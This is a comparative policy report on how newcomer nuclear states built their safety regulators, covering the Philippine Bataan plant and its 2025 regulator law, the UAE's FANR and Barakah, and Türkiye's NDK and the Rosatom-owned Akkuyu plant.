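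Justice Plana wrote the main ruling of 11 February 1986 in *Nuclear Free Philippine Coalition v. National Power Corporation*. The evidence was the commission's pamphlets. In one, published in 1985, the commission praised the safety of nuclear power and listed the benefits of starting up the Bataan plant, including savings of $160 million a year on oil. In another, it wrote that nuclear power was safe and economical and "should work for us too". It was still handing out the pamphlets in March 1985, nine months after the application for an operating licence. Three of the commissioners had held senior posts at the commission when the older pamphlets appeared.

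The court decided three things:

- It would not rule on whether the commissioners were competent, since nobody had challenged their appointments in the proper way.
- The gaps in the application, which lacked information on the operator's finances, its fuel supply and its insurance for nuclear damage, could be filled during the hearing.
- The commissioners had prejudged the plant's safety and could take no further part in the case. A reconstituted commission was to reopen the hearing and let the opponents finish questioning witnesses on quality assurance.

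The court did not find the plant unsafe. Justice Patajo, dissenting, doubted that the pamphlets showed the commissioners' own views and asked who would decide the case if all of them had to leave. The country had only one body that could license a reactor, so a ruling against its members left nobody to issue or refuse the licence. A larger nuclear country might have had other qualified people to call on.

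### How much of the failure was the regulator's

The ruling came two weeks before President Ferdinand Marcos fled the country and ten weeks before the explosion at Chernobyl, the two events people most often connect with the plant's end. Bias in the regulator had therefore already stopped the licensing before either event. But the court had ordered a fresh hearing, and a new commission might have granted the licence. The stop became permanent when the new government of Corazon Aquino, which had good reason to distrust Marcos's largest project, made the political decision not to run the plant in the year of the Chernobyl accident.

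The regulator cannot be blamed for most of the cost. Published figures differ widely. Inquirer's *Bishops adamant no to nuclear power* (2014) puts government spending on construction at $1.05 billion, plus more than a billion pesos in interest up to 2008 and 40 million pesos a year for upkeep. World Nuclear News' *Philippines streamlines licensing for nuclear projects* gives a completion cost of $460 million, which looks like an early estimate, since the Export-Import Bank alone had authorised more than that in 1976. Asian Journal's *Bataan nuclear plant's future hinges on new independent regulator* says the price began at about half a billion dollars and grew. A news agency report reposted in nuclear-news' *Philippines' Marcos says 'perhaps time to revisit nuclear energy'* (2026) blames corruption as well as safety concerns for the plant's failure to start operating. A nuclear regulator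 has no say over what a state pays or who takes a commission, so even an excellent one could not have prevented the corruption.

The contract, the choice of site and the 1979 inquiry all took place under martial law, which lasted from 1972 to 1981. A better statute would probably have changed little in those years, because commissioners who displeased the president had no parliament or free press to defend them. The Three Mile Island reactor accident in the United States in March 1979 raised new safety questions about the plant, which was already under construction. In one of its pamphlets, the commission mentioned the accident mainly to say that nobody had died.

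The lack of an independent regulator had a narrower but serious effect. By 1986 the state had a finished plant but no safety verdict that a sceptical citizen had reason to believe. An independent body working from 1974 could have rejected the Napot Point site before the money was spent. Alternatively, it could have approved the site on evidence that remained credible after the change of government, and the plant might then have run.

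### The repair

The commission's successor, the Philippine Nuclear Research Institute, both did research and regulated radioactive material, while the Food and Drug Administration oversaw radiation-emitting devices. Interest in nuclear power returned at intervals. A government task force reviewed a 2009 feasibility study of the Bataan plant and the safety of its site (IAEA, 2018). When the IAEA's INIR missions visited in 2018 and 2024, the country still had no law creating a separate regulator. Congress passed one in June 2025, and President Ferdinand Marcos Jr., the son of the president who bought the reactor, approved it on 18 September.

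*Republic Act No. 12305*, the Philippine National Nuclear Energy Safety Act, establishes the Philippine Atomic Energy Regulatory Authority (PhilATOM), which has sole jurisdiction over nuclear and radiation safety, security and safeguards. PhilATOM can license, inspect without notice, station inspectors at a plant and revoke permits, and an inspector who sees immediate danger can suspend work on the spot. Fines run from 50,000 to 100 million pesos, with a daily addition for repeated violations. Nobody may site, build or operate a nuclear facility without PhilATOM's authorisation, which any revival of Bataan would also need. The law also bars nuclear facilities from areas that PhilATOM classes as high-risk for earthquakes or eruptions, so the old dispute over Napot Point would go to the regulator first.

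The president appoints the director general and four deputies, who together form the governing council. Members serve five-year terms, with the first deputies' terms staggered, and can be removed only for just cause. Neither they nor their close relatives may hold an interest in the companies they regulate. Only one of the deputies needs a degree in nuclear science or engineering. Terms are renewable, so a member hoping for reappointment has some reason to please the president. The president must also approve donations from foreign governments and any waiver of the law's restrictions on novel reactor types.

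PhilATOM keeps its fees in a fund that executive offices may not redirect. For up to ten years it also receives half a centavo per kilowatt-hour from an existing charge on electricity bills. World Nuclear News' *Philippines advances plans for nuclear power as energy demand rises* (2026) gives peak demand as 20.1 gigawatts. If average demand is about 70 per cent of that, the levy would raise some 600 million pesos a year, or roughly $10 million. Over five years it would raise about $50 million, which is within the $40 million to $80 million that the IAEA's labour estimates imply for preparing a regulator before the contract.

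The inspectors' funding looks weaker in later years. The law caps the total fees on a nuclear plant at two centavos per kilowatt-hour sold, so a 1.2-gigawatt plant running 90 per cent of the time would owe at most about 190 million pesos a year, less than a third of the levy. Once the levy ends, the inspectors will depend heavily on annual votes in Congress for their funding.

The law requires PhilATOM to draw on foreign reviews. An applicant must name a standard design or reference plant, and if its own design matches, PhilATOM must make "maximum utilization" of an experienced foreign regulator's assessment and consider accepting it outright. PhilATOM must still review the site and any departures from that design itself, and it has at most 18 months to decide on construction. This is a sensible use of scarce engineers for a new office, provided it has enough of them to recognise which departures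 matter.

The law's weakest provision concerns timing. PhilATOM has one year to take over the old agencies' staff and functions, but that year starts only when the council exists, and the law sets no deadline for the president to appoint it. PhilATOM must nevertheless issue detailed rules within 180 days of the law taking effect. In November 2026, more than a year after the signing, *Philippines Launches Independent Nuclear Watchdog to Ensure Safety and Governance* (Virata, 2026) still described an authority that the government was preparing to put into operation. William Magwood, head of the Nuclear Energy Agency, a body of mostly wealthy countries, told a workshop in Manila that regulations and programmes were not enough without "the right people in place".

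The plant project is moving faster. Hilotin (*Philippines*) reported in August 2026 that five provinces were on a shortlist for the first commercial plant, and the government wants 1.2 gigawatts by 2032. On the IAEA's shortest estimate for a large plant, a country ready to invite bids today would finish in late 2033. Small modular reactors might be quicker, if suppliers keep their promises. The Department of Energy, which is promoting the 2032 target, also co-hosted the November workshop, which was partly meant to raise investors' confidence (Romero, 2026, *Regulatory backbone for nuke power underway*). Until the council takes office, the department is helping to set up the regulator that may have to reject its plant.

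## The United Arab Emirates: a nuclear regulator staffed first from abroad

The United Arab Emirates gets about a quarter of its electricity from four South Korean reactors at Barakah, in the emirate of Abu Dhabi. It created a regulator, the Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation (FANR), in September 2009 and chose its reactor supplier three months later. FANR had 17 staff that year. It filled its senior posts with foreigners, borrowed many of its rules and much of its first safety review, and trained Emirati successors while it was licensing the plant.

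### Sixteen years from policy to full operation

The UAE government began work on a nuclear policy in 2006 and spent 11 months consulting its own ministries, supplier countries and the IAEA, according to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to the United Arab Emirates* (2011). The published policy renounced uranium enrichment and the reprocessing of spent fuel, either of which can yield material for weapons. The IAEA's 2022 profile of the programme, *United Arab Emirates*, covers most of the later steps.

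| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2008 | The government publishes its nuclear policy |
| September 2009 | The nuclear law creates FANR |
| December 2009 | Abu Dhabi's ruler creates the Emirates Nuclear Energy Corporation (ENEC), which four days later picks a team led by the Korea Electric Power Corporation (KEPCO) |
| February 2010 | FANR licenses the selection of the site |
| December 2010 | ENEC applies to build Units 1 and 2 |
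| July 2012 | FANR grants the construction licence, and work on Unit 1 begins |
| March 2015 | ENEC applies for an operating licence for Units 1 and 2 |
| February 2020 | FANR grants the first operating licence, for Unit 1 |
| April 2021 | Unit 1 enters commercial operation |
| September 2024 | Unit 4 enters commercial operation, which completes the plant |

According to the 2011 review, ENEC planned to start commercial operation at Barakah on 1 May 2017 and to finish all four units by 2020. It missed both targets by about four years, which contradicts a 2026 claim by Clare Simmons of the law firm Gowling WLG that Barakah was one of the very few modern nuclear projects to meet its original schedule.

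The UAE took the early steps very fast. When ENEC chose KEPCO, FANR probably had few of the staff and rules that the IAEA wants in place by that point. ENEC was so new that other officials must have run most of the tender. The IAEA did not review the country's general readiness until January 2011, more than a year after ENEC's choice. Its experts examined the site in November 2011, 21 months after FANR had licensed it.

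This order of events is closer to the Philippine one than the programme's reputation suggests. But unlike the Philippine commission, FANR issued its construction licence before work on the first reactor began, and it also hired people who had done the job before.

### A board of nationals and a staff of foreigners

The United Arab Emirates' *Federal Law by Decree No. 6 of 2009* (2009) gives FANR its own legal personality and budget, and the sole right to issue, suspend or refuse nuclear licences. Its inspectors may enter a site at any time. FANR is a federal body that reports once a year to the Minister of Presidential Affairs, while ENEC belongs to the government of Abu Dhabi. The IAEA's reviewers approved of this reporting line because the ministry does not run energy policy.

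A board of at least seven people governs FANR. The Cabinet appoints them for renewable three-year terms, and all must be Emirati nationals with no part in any activity that FANR regulates. The director general, who may be a foreigner, manages the staff, reviews licence applications and makes recommendations to the board. The board makes the decisions, so Emiratis decided on licences even though foreign specialists did most of the technical work.

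FANR's first director general was an American, William Travers. World Nuclear News' *UAE adopts nuclear law* describes him as a former executive director for operations at the NRC, the US agency that had licensed the export of the Bataan reactor. Christer Viktorsson, his deputy for operations by 2012, succeeded him in 2015 and led FANR until 2026.

### Borrowed rules and a borrowed review

The nuclear law requires FANR to take account of IAEA safety standards when it writes its regulations. For detail, FANR drew heavily on the NRC's guidance. Simmons describes the result as a mixture of goal-based principles, which state what a plant must achieve, and prescriptive rules, which state how. Because South Korean rules resemble American ones, a design that already met South Korea's rules could meet FANR's without much reworking. The IAEA's reviewers thought that this resemblance had greatly eased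 FANR's work. They also found that FANR had issued one radiation protection regulation for nuclear plants and another for everything else, and that neither fully matched the IAEA's standards, which is the kind of flaw that borrowing can produce.

In May 2010 FANR signed an agreement with the Korea Institute of Nuclear Safety, which reviews reactors for the South Korean state. Ian Grant, a former deputy head of FANR, explained how his colleagues used it in World Nuclear News' *UAE regulatory experience provides lessons for SMR deployment* (2020):

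1. ENEC's safety report marked where the Barakah design was the same as that of the reference plant, Shin Kori in South Korea, and where it differed.
2. Where the two matched, FANR used translated copies of the Korean safety evaluation. Korean officials held workshops on their findings and answered questions online.
3. Where the site, the design or the planned operation differed, FANR did its own review.

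Outside contractors supplied specialists that FANR lacked. For example, FANR had no fire protection engineer, so it hired one through a contract. Each contractor handled defined packages of work, and an experienced FANR employee led each package.

Accounts differ on the size of the effort, but Grant's and the IAEA's both put contractors at about half of it. Grant recalled about 30 full-time staff and a similar number of contractors. The IAEA's 2011 report gives 18 person-years of contracted work, half of the total. The 2022 profile mentions more than 60 FANR staff and three consulting firms, but its staff figure probably includes people who worked on the review only part of the time.

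Hiring the contractors in the United States and Europe reduced but did not eliminate FANR's dependence on the supplier state. South Korean engineers had developed the APR-1400, the Barakah design, from an American one, so an American reviewer would share many of its designers' assumptions. When FANR licensed construction at Barakah in 2012, it could use Korean calculations and construction experience, but no APR-1400 had yet operated. The reference plant, Shin Kori 3, was the first APR-1400 anywhere and began operating in December 2016, more than four years later. The NRC did not certify the design until 2019.

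### How the staff changed

Published counts of FANR's staff look consistent only when they are set side by side. Viktorsson gave the table's first and fourth counts in the IAEA's *Governing New Nuclear Power Programmes* (2021), a webinar for newcomer countries, and the fifth at a press briefing that Rasheed reported in *76% of UAE's nuclear regulation workforce comprises Emiratis*.

| Date | Staff | Emirati nationals | Foreigners |
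|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 17 | not published | not published |
| September 2011 | 128 | not published | "high proportion" |
| Undated, probably between 2011 and 2021 | 202 | 125 (62%) | 77 |
| April 2021 | 245 | about 167 (68%) | about 78 |
| Early 2025 | 254 | about 193 (76%) | about 61 |

Simmons's figure for 2026 is 70 per cent. If the total had stayed the same, that would mean about 15 fewer Emiratis than a year earlier, which is unlikely for an organisation trying to raise their number. Her figure is more likely rounded or out of date.

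FANR added about 42 Emiratis between the undated count and 2021 while keeping almost the same number of foreigners. Its foreign staff shrank only after 2021, by about 17. These headcounts include clerks and managers, so they do not show who could judge a safety analysis. In 2021 FANR said it no longer depended on contractors for licensing and inspection, but it still described its foreign staff as the leaders of the contractors' assessment work.

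In September 2011, while the construction licence was under review, FANR had many vacancies and its nuclear safety department had 27 people. The IAEA's reviewers called the large share of expatriates "a vulnerability" and worried that the authority relied too much on a few individuals. They wanted targets for Emirati staff at every level, but advised against a wholly Emirati regulator because foreign experts would remain useful.

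### Students who had to stay

The government needed an estimated 2,300 qualified people for the whole programme by 2020. To find them, FANR, ENEC and Khalifa University in Abu Dhabi ran a joint scheme that had 166 students at home and abroad by late 2011. Each student had to work for five years at either FANR or ENEC and could choose between them on comparable terms, which kept ENEC from outbidding FANR for the same few engineers. The IAEA's reviewers singled out this arrangement as good practice.

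The university opened its nuclear engineering department in September 2010. Ten years later it had produced 73 graduates: 31 with an undergraduate minor, 39 with a master's degree and 3 with a doctorate. That is a small fraction of 2,300, so overseas courses, on-the-job training and foreign recruitment must have supplied most of the rest. By 2021, FANR had put about 30 young Emiratis through its programme for trainee engineers. By early 2025, it had 84 inspectors in a qualification programme.

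For a regulator, 73 graduates may be enough, since FANR's nuclear safety department planned to have only 48 people at the end of 2013. Experience was much harder to produce, because a graduate who started in 2012 had no finished reactor to inspect for years. Foreign managers supplied that experience, and mentoring Emiratis was part of their job from the start.

### The tests

The Fukushima accident happened in March 2011, less than three months after ENEC applied for a construction licence. FANR asked ENEC for a new safety assessment and eventually approved 31 design changes, many of them meant to keep the reactors cool if the site lost all power. ENEC had already signed its contract with KEPCO, but FANR insisted on the changes. FANR still issued the construction licence within three weeks of ENEC's target date for the first concrete. The timing may reflect an efficient regulator or one working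 to the company's schedule, and the dates alone are not enough to tell which.

A quality scandal in South Korea tested FANR's reliance on the Korean safety review. In 2012 and 2013, Korean investigators found forged quality certificates for thousands of reactor parts. The suspect parts included control cables at Shin Kori 3, which the operator had to replace. A safety evaluation checks whether a cable built to specification will do its job, so it cannot detect a forged test result. FANR's main defence was to inspect manufacturers, with help from Korean regulators. The law also entitles it to demand information about suppliers, even when that information is proprietary.

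Workers at Barakah found voids in the concrete of containment buildings, the thick shells that hold in radioactive material after an accident. They found the first at Unit 3 in 2017, but the public did not learn of the voids until late 2018. Repairs followed, and Unit 3 started up in September 2022. The discovery counts in favour of the checks on site, but disclosure was slow even though the law requires FANR to publish summaries of its inspection findings.

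The most expensive test was whether the plant's staff were ready to run it. KEPCO finished handing over Unit 1's systems for commissioning in May 2017, the month the unit should have started commercial operation. ENEC then postponed fuel loading, first to 2018 and later to around the start of 2020, saying that Nawah, the plant's operating company, needed more time to train its operators and pass outside assessments. ENEC owns 82 per cent of Nawah and KEPCO owns 18 per cent. In 2011 ENEC had expected Koreans to make up between half and three-quarters of the operators for at least ten years. FANR based its licence decision on proof that the builders had followed the requirements, a report on Nawah's readiness, and its own safety evaluation. It granted the licence in February 2020, almost three years after the handover.

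The IAEA's reviewers had asked in 2011 how the government would react if FANR caused a delay. FANR's managers assured them that safety would come first, but both sides knew that the question was still hypothetical. The long wait is the best evidence that the assurance was sincere, but it isn't proof, because ENEC announced the postponements itself and no public dispute shows FANR refusing something that the company still wanted. In its 2021 presentation, FANR also described its licensing as "consistent with the readiness and needs of the owner/operator", although a regulator should consider only the owner's readiness.

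On 17 May 2026, during wartime, a drone hit a generator outside the Barakah plant's inner perimeter, and Unit 3 relied on emergency diesel generators for about 24 hours, according to the Arms Control Association's *Drone Strike on UAE Nuclear Plant Raises Concerns*. The head of the IAEA called the attack a "serious compromise of nuclear safety" (Gulf Times' *UAE nuclear plant attack 'serious compromise of nuclear safety'* (2026)). FANR had eight resident inspectors at the plant when its new director general visited in June (Rasheed's *UAE regulator intensifies oversight of Barakah Nuclear Power Plant operations and safety* (2026)).

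### What the peer reviewers found

By 2021 FANR had received 11 IAEA-led international review missions, in addition to advisory visits. Few newcomers to nuclear power have invited so much scrutiny. In January 2011, the first general review team praised how the regulator and the utility cooperated without compromising their independence, according to ANTARA News' *IAEA review finds UAE nuclear power programme progressing well*.

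The review of FANR itself followed that December. Thirteen senior regulators from 12 countries, among them one South Korean and one American, spent ten days in Abu Dhabi. They found suitable arrangements for the work then in hand and judged FANR's effective independence "high and satisfactory". Their criticisms concerned gaps around the regulator more than its technical work:

- The country had no finished policy on radioactive waste.
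- The bodies that would respond to an emergency had not settled who would do what.
- The reviewers could not confirm that anyone could appeal against FANR's decisions outside FANR. They suggested an independent body for this.

Eleven experts returned for a ten-day IAEA follow-up mission in 2015 (UAE Mission to the IAEA's *UAE hosts IAEA's IRRS follow-up mission* (2015)). After the drone strike at Barakah, a six-person IAEA team credited FANR with effective oversight and recommended stronger emergency arrangements and better coordination between those responsible for safety and those responsible for security (World Nuclear News' *IAEA says Barakah drone-strike response was effective* (2026)). Emergency coordination had also been a weak point in 2011.

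Another mission studied how FANR learns from the plant's operating record. Al Bayan's *الوكالة الدولية للطاقة الذرية تشيد بإنجازات الإمارات في الأمان النووي* (2026), which carries the state news agency's account, reports praise for clear staff responsibilities. It also mentions work on staff qualification requirements and on methods for judging how human performance affects safety, which is probably a polite rendering of the mission's advice. If so, FANR is still building competence five years after the first reactor entered service.

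### How much money explains

Salaries are small compared with the cost of building the reactors, which weakens the common objection that only a rich state could copy this approach. If each of 250 employees cost $200,000 a year, a generous assumption, staff would cost FANR $50 million a year, or 0.25 per cent of the reactors' roughly $20 billion price.

Wealth helped more by letting the UAE attract senior people from established regulators while its own students were still at university, and by letting it leave a nearly finished reactor idle for almost three years. A government that had borrowed heavily and was short of electricity would have found that wait much harder to accept, and would have put pressure on its regulator.

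### Who stands above both regulator and company

More troublingly, some Emiratis doubted at the beginning that the new regulator could avoid conflicts of interest. In *Independent regulator to monitor UAE nuclear power*, a 2009 article in The National, the political scientist Abdulkhaleq Abdulla said that the country already had many rules against such conflicts and that officials broke them daily. Justin Dargin, an energy specialist in Dubai, was more hopeful because he expected officials in the United States and Europe to watch every step.

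Dargin was largely right about the scrutiny, and the foreign staff added to it. A specialist with a reputation in Washington or Stockholm has fewer ties to Abu Dhabi's ruling circle and more to lose professionally from approving something unsafe. But that specialist still depends on the government for the job. The law allows the Cabinet to replace a board member for conduct against FANR's interests, and it lists "requirements of public interest" among the grounds for replacing the director general. The government could use either provision to remove someone over a decision it disliked.

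Domestic scrutiny is much weaker. FANR publishes draft regulations for comment, and the law requires it to publish its licences and the reasons for its decisions, except for whatever it considers confidential. But the UAE has no political parties, and its press is tightly restricted. An Emirati citizen has no obvious way to do what opponents of the Bataan plant did and get a biased regulator taken off a case. Under the 2019 version of the nuclear law, a disappointed licence applicant still appeals to FANR's own board, and the law makes no similar provision for anyone else.

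The choice of FANR's third director general illustrates the problem. In June 2026 the president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, appointed Hamad Al Kaabi by federal decree, at the rank of a ministry undersecretary (Sharjah 24's *UAE President appoints Hamad Al Kaabi as FANR Director-General* (2026)). Under the 2019 version of the law, the board makes this appointment. Al Kaabi knows the programme well. He had been deputy chairman of FANR's board since 2009 and the country's representative to the IAEA since 2008, according to Gulf News' *Long-time FANR architect takes helm of UAE nuclear regulatory body*. But throughout that time he was also the government's special representative for international nuclear cooperation, so he helped to govern the regulator while representing the programme abroad. He also met the IAEA's reviewers in 2011 to discuss the board, when they were relying partly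 on a board representative's word that FANR was independent.

ENEC's *President Establishes Emirates Nuclear Energy Corporation* (2009) records that Sheikh Mohamed, then crown prince of Abu Dhabi, named the state company's first board. Seventeen years later he chose the head of FANR, the authority that regulates the company. FANR's engineers may well be able to tell him that a reactor is unsafe, but the law gives them little protection if he does not welcome the warning.

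## Türkiye: regulating a plant that the foreign supplier owns

Türkiye's first nuclear power plant is at Akkuyu, on the Mediterranean coast in Mersin province. Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, is financing and building its four 1,200-megawatt reactors and will run them. It also owns almost all of the company that holds the licences. Akkuyu is the first nuclear plant to use this arrangement, which is called build-own-operate. Its owner and builder belong to the same corporation, whereas the UAE's regulator dealt with an Emirati owner that had its own reasons to check the Korean builder's work.

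### Why Russia owns the plant

Türkiye began studying nuclear power in 1965 and licensed the Akkuyu site in 1976, but built nothing there for more than thirty years, largely for financial reasons. According to the IAEA's *Türkiye* (2022), a profile of the programme, a Swedish project collapsed in 1980 after a loan guarantee was withdrawn. The government then asked suppliers to finance the plants, run them for a time and hand them over. The German bidder withdrew. The Canadian bidder wanted the Turkish state to guarantee the credit, and the government refused. It shelved another tender in 2000, and a 2008 competition attracted one bidder and was cancelled.

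Direct talks with Russia began in February 2010, and the two governments signed an agreement on 12 May.

| Question | What the agreement provides | What Türkiye keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the plant? | Akkuyu Nuclear, a company under Turkish law in which the Russian share can never fall below 51% | The chance for Turkish or other investors to buy up to 49% |
| Who pays for it? | Russia, at an estimated $20 billion | No construction debt |
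| Who runs it? | Akkuyu Nuclear, which must also dismantle it | Licensing and inspection under Turkish law |
| Who buys the electricity? | A Turkish state company takes 70% of the output of Units 1 and 2 and 30% from Units 3 and 4, for 15 years | A fixed price of 12.35 US cents per kilowatt-hour; Akkuyu Nuclear must make up any shortfall |
| Who provides the site? | Türkiye, free of charge until the plant is dismantled | Ownership of the grid that carries the power |

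In 2022 Rosatom's companies held more than 99 per cent of the shares in Akkuyu Nuclear, and Akkuyu Nuclear itself held the rest. The guaranteed purchases cover half of the plant's output, and Rosatom will have to find buyers for the other half. If all four reactors run 90 per cent of the time, the guarantee will be worth about $2.2 billion a year.

### What leverage the host has left

Under the build-own-operate model, delay costs the Turkish treasury little because it isn't paying interest on an unfinished reactor. A Turkish regulator that wants more time therefore puts less financial strain on its own government than one in a country that borrowed to build. But Rosatom has a strong reason to press for an early start. A year's delay to Unit 1 postpones roughly $760 million in guaranteed sales for the Russian owner, and the price isn't adjusted for inflation, which has cut its real value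 by about a third since 2010. Turkish ministers also want the electricity, which should eventually cover about a tenth of national demand.

Under build-own-operate, the host loses the knowledgeable national customer that the IAEA recommends, such as the Emirati company that postponed fuel loading at Barakah. Defenders of the model can reply that a supplier that has to run a plant for 60 years will pay for its own bad welds. This is a good argument about reliability but a weaker one about rare, severe accidents, since much of the harm would fall on people in Türkiye. The supplier's incentive also does nothing to build Turkish expertise.

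Akkuyu Nuclear has its own checks. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to Türkiye* (2022) reports that the company, which then had 2,300 employees, described its main tasks as independent review of design changes and quality control of construction. But these employees worked for a subsidiary and were checking work for which its parent was responsible, so the regulator was the main Turkish body in a position to find fault.

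The regulator has the most leverage before the reactor starts. Refusing a permit at that stage would hurt Russia far more than Türkiye, while closing a working plant would deprive Türkiye of a large amount of electricity. Rosatom cannot remove the reactors, but the plant needs Russian staff, and its operating company plans to buy fuel from Rosatom's fuel subsidiary throughout the plant's life. The owner of an AI campus would be in a stronger position in one respect, because chips are far easier to remove than reactors.

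Türkiye also has to plan for decommissioning the plant. Akkuyu Nuclear pays 0.15 cents per kilowatt-hour of guaranteed sales into a decommissioning fund, or about $400 million over the 15 years for all four reactors. It also owes contributions on its other sales, at rates that a Turkish board sets each year. As a safeguard, the 2022 nuclear law bars the plant from getting an operating licence until that board confirms that the company has provided enough financial security to cover an early closure.

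### From one atomic authority to three bodies

The Turkish Atomic Energy Authority (TAEK), created in 1982, did nuclear research, operated some facilities and regulated the whole field, including its own facilities. TAEK recognised the Russian company as the owner of the Akkuyu plant in February 2011 and received the company's updated site report in May 2012. It did not approve the final version of the site data until February 2017. This long review suggests that TAEK did not approve the project automatically, although a diplomatic rupture between Ankara and Moscow in 2015 and 2016 probably accounts for part of the time. The company applied for a construction licence in March 2017. TAEK granted it on 2 April 2018, and builders poured the first concrete the next day.

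Three months later, the government took regulation away from TAEK. A decree created the Nuclear Regulatory Authority, known by its Turkish initials NDK, and moved TAEK's regulatory staff there. Another agency, TENMAK, took over research and, later, responsibility for radioactive waste. The company NÜTED became the regulator's technical support organisation. NDK's first board took office in February 2019, almost nine years after the agreement with Russia and ten months after the construction licence. The board therefore had no say in the choice of site, supplier or licensing rules for the first unit.

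The new authority then lost its legal basis because the Constitutional Court annulled the decree on procedural grounds in 2021. Law No. 7381 and a presidential decree replaced it in March 2022 with much the same content. The IAEA's reviewers found that NDK's staff had tried twice since the new law to penalise a licence holder, once over a hospital whose new owner had no licence. The board dropped both cases because the violations dated from the months when NDK had no power to impose penalties.

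### The link to the energy ministry

Every Turkish regulator must have a ministry that represents it in parliament and presents its budget there. The Ministry of Energy and Natural Resources, which promotes nuclear power and coordinates the national programme, does this for NDK. This legal link, called association, gives the ministry no authority over NDK, and the presidential decree forbids anyone from instructing NDK on its decisions.

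The IRRS team, 16 senior regulators from 15 countries, spent 12 days in Türkiye in September 2022. It concluded that Turkish law provided adequately for an independent regulator, and it made no recommendation about the ministry. Team members gave less reassuring accounts of their own countries. They said that some regulators work well under the same ministry as the promoters, and that a ministry that understands nuclear power may get its regulator money in time. But they also said that sharing a ministry can make outsiders doubt the regulator, and can prevent it from taking a conflict between promotion and safety directly to the government. In some countries with this arrangement, regulators tended not to use their independence fully, and the advice from that experience was to avoid the arrangement where possible.

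The president's power of appointment is probably a greater weakness than the link. The president appoints all five members of NDK's board, including its head, and also leads the government that made the agreement with Russia. The reviewers noted that staff whom NDK recruits from a licence holder may inspect their former employer without a waiting period, although initial training delays this in practice. They also described NDK's income in one place as mainly fees and in another as money from the state budget. If fees dominate, much of that income could come from Akkuyu.

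The public can do little to make up for these weaknesses. NDK publishes its draft regulations for comment, but the law gives citizens no part in licensing decisions, and NDK does not publish its inspection reports. Anyone may challenge an administrative decision in court, but challengers start at a disadvantage because they cannot read the inspection findings.

### Rules that NDK may be unable to enforce

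Türkiye did not have enough rules of its own for a large power reactor. A 2012 directive therefore lets the applicant propose a list of rules for its plant, called the licensing basis, in a fixed order of priority:

1. Turkish regulations
2. The IAEA's safety fundamentals and requirements
3. The regulations of the supplier's country, in this case Russia
4. The regulations of other countries, where gaps remain

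If two rules on the list conflict, the higher one prevails. The applicant also proposes a reference plant and explains how its own design differs. TAEK approved the list for Akkuyu in November 2012 and a revised version two years later. It accepted Novovoronezh II, a Russian plant of the same general type, as the reference. That was a sounder choice than Barakah's because the first reactor at Novovoronezh II was in commercial operation when TAEK licensed construction at Akkuyu.

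The approval process for the list is weak. The reviewers found that the regulator checks only whether the applicant followed the directive when preparing the list. The supplier's own company therefore drew up the rules for judging its plant, and no Turkish official had to confirm that they were sufficient.

The Russian rules matter a lot because the Turkish ones are incomplete. In 2022 NDK's regulations did not cover fire safety, learning from other plants' operation, or defence in depth (the principle that several independent barriers should each be able to stop an accident). NDK was drafting a new safety regulation to fill these gaps. It was still licensing under a 1983 decree whose permit types did not match those in the 2022 law, and it did not require periodic safety reviews of nuclear plants. The reviewers urged NDK to finish the new licensing regulation as soon as possible.

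Turkish courts have signalled that NDK cannot punish a breach of Russian codes and standards, because Turkish law does not specifically describe them. NDK's staff read the 2022 law differently but feared that Akkuyu Nuclear could sue and have a fine overturned. NDK may therefore be unable to fine the company in the areas where the regulator relies on Russian rules. It can still withhold the next permit, but that is a far heavier sanction and difficult to use for a minor fault. The reviewers recommended changing the law or regulations so that NDK could enforce the entire licensing basis. A newcomer that borrows rules should make them enforceable before it licenses anything, which takes little more than careful drafting.

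### Who inspects the site

In September 2022 NDK had filled 211 of its 381 budgeted posts, leaving 45 per cent vacant. Its inspection department had 19 authorised inspectors. None had completed the year-long qualification programme set out in NDK's own regulation, because the programme was still a draft. They had been authorised on the basis of earlier experience and training, and another 17 candidates were waiting for the programme to start.

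NÜTED made up much of the shortfall. NDK owns all of its shares and uses it as a consultant. NDK describes a task, NÜTED estimates the cost, and the two sign an agreement. In 2021 NÜTED's staff spent 2,256 person-days watching the work at Akkuyu, while NDK's own inspectors spent 488. At the time of the review, about 21 NÜTED employees worked at the site alongside one resident NDK inspector and three trainees.

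NDK's procedures require its own staff to lead inspections and take all final decisions. But the reviewers found that NDK had no fully documented way of judging whether NÜTED's work was good enough, and listed this among its main challenges. If an authority cannot assess its adviser's work, the adviser in practice makes some of the decisions. NDK could put an experienced employee in charge of each task, as FANR did with its contractors, but only if it had enough of them.

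The inspectors recorded 37 findings at Akkuyu in 2021, and Akkuyu Nuclear had 15 working days to explain and correct each one. NÜTED staff travelled abroad to inspect most of the factories making the plant's components, where NDK had made 88 findings since 2019 and closed 68. The public knows much less about individual defects. Turkish newspapers reported in 2019 that concrete in the foundation of Unit 1 had cracked and that the builders had to replace it. NDK carried out one special inspection at the site after someone raised concerns about activities there, but it had no written guidance on which events should lead to such an inspection or how large it should be.

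The most serious gap was in preparing for commissioning and operation. In September 2022, NDK had no approved inspection programme for either stage, and the resident inspector had received no guidance on how his job would change. NDK's staff knew this and were visiting experienced regulators to learn. Unit 1 was due to start in 2023. If Rosatom had kept to that schedule, NDK would have had little more than a year to write the programme and train people to use it, but the plant's delay has given it three more years.

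Some of NDK's training came from outside its relationship with Russia. The European Union funded placements and on-the-job training for NDK staff at other regulators and expert companies, under programmes for candidate countries and for nuclear safety. NDK also has cooperation agreements with regulators in Finland, Hungary, Czechia and Ukraine, which have long supervised Russian-designed reactors, and in Belarus, which already runs the same type as Akkuyu's. These regulators are useful to NDK because they know where Russian designs cause problems and have no stake in Rosatom's schedule.

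### Scholars who owe the state their service

Turkish universities trained nuclear engineers for decades before there was a plant to employ them. Hacettepe University in Ankara has graduated about 600 since 1982. According to the IAEA's profile, 15 per cent of them work in nuclear jobs abroad, mainly in the United States, and 25 per cent work in Turkish public bodies connected with the nuclear programme. Most of the others work in other fields or are still studying.

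The government responded by attaching a work obligation to the training. The education ministry pays for master's degrees and doctorates at foreign universities, and each graduate must then work for the sponsoring institution for twice as long as the studies lasted. About 500 students have gone abroad for four public bodies. NDK chose its own students' fields and thesis subjects to match its needs.

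The IRRS team named the scheme as its only good practice. Its summary says that 132 students were studying abroad for NDK in 2022, but the detailed figures show that 132 was the total number sent since the scheme began:

| Students sent abroad for NDK, September 2022 | Number |
|---|---|
| Finished and working at NDK | 29 |
| Expected to start work within six years | 96 |
| Not accounted for | 7 |
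| Total | 132 |

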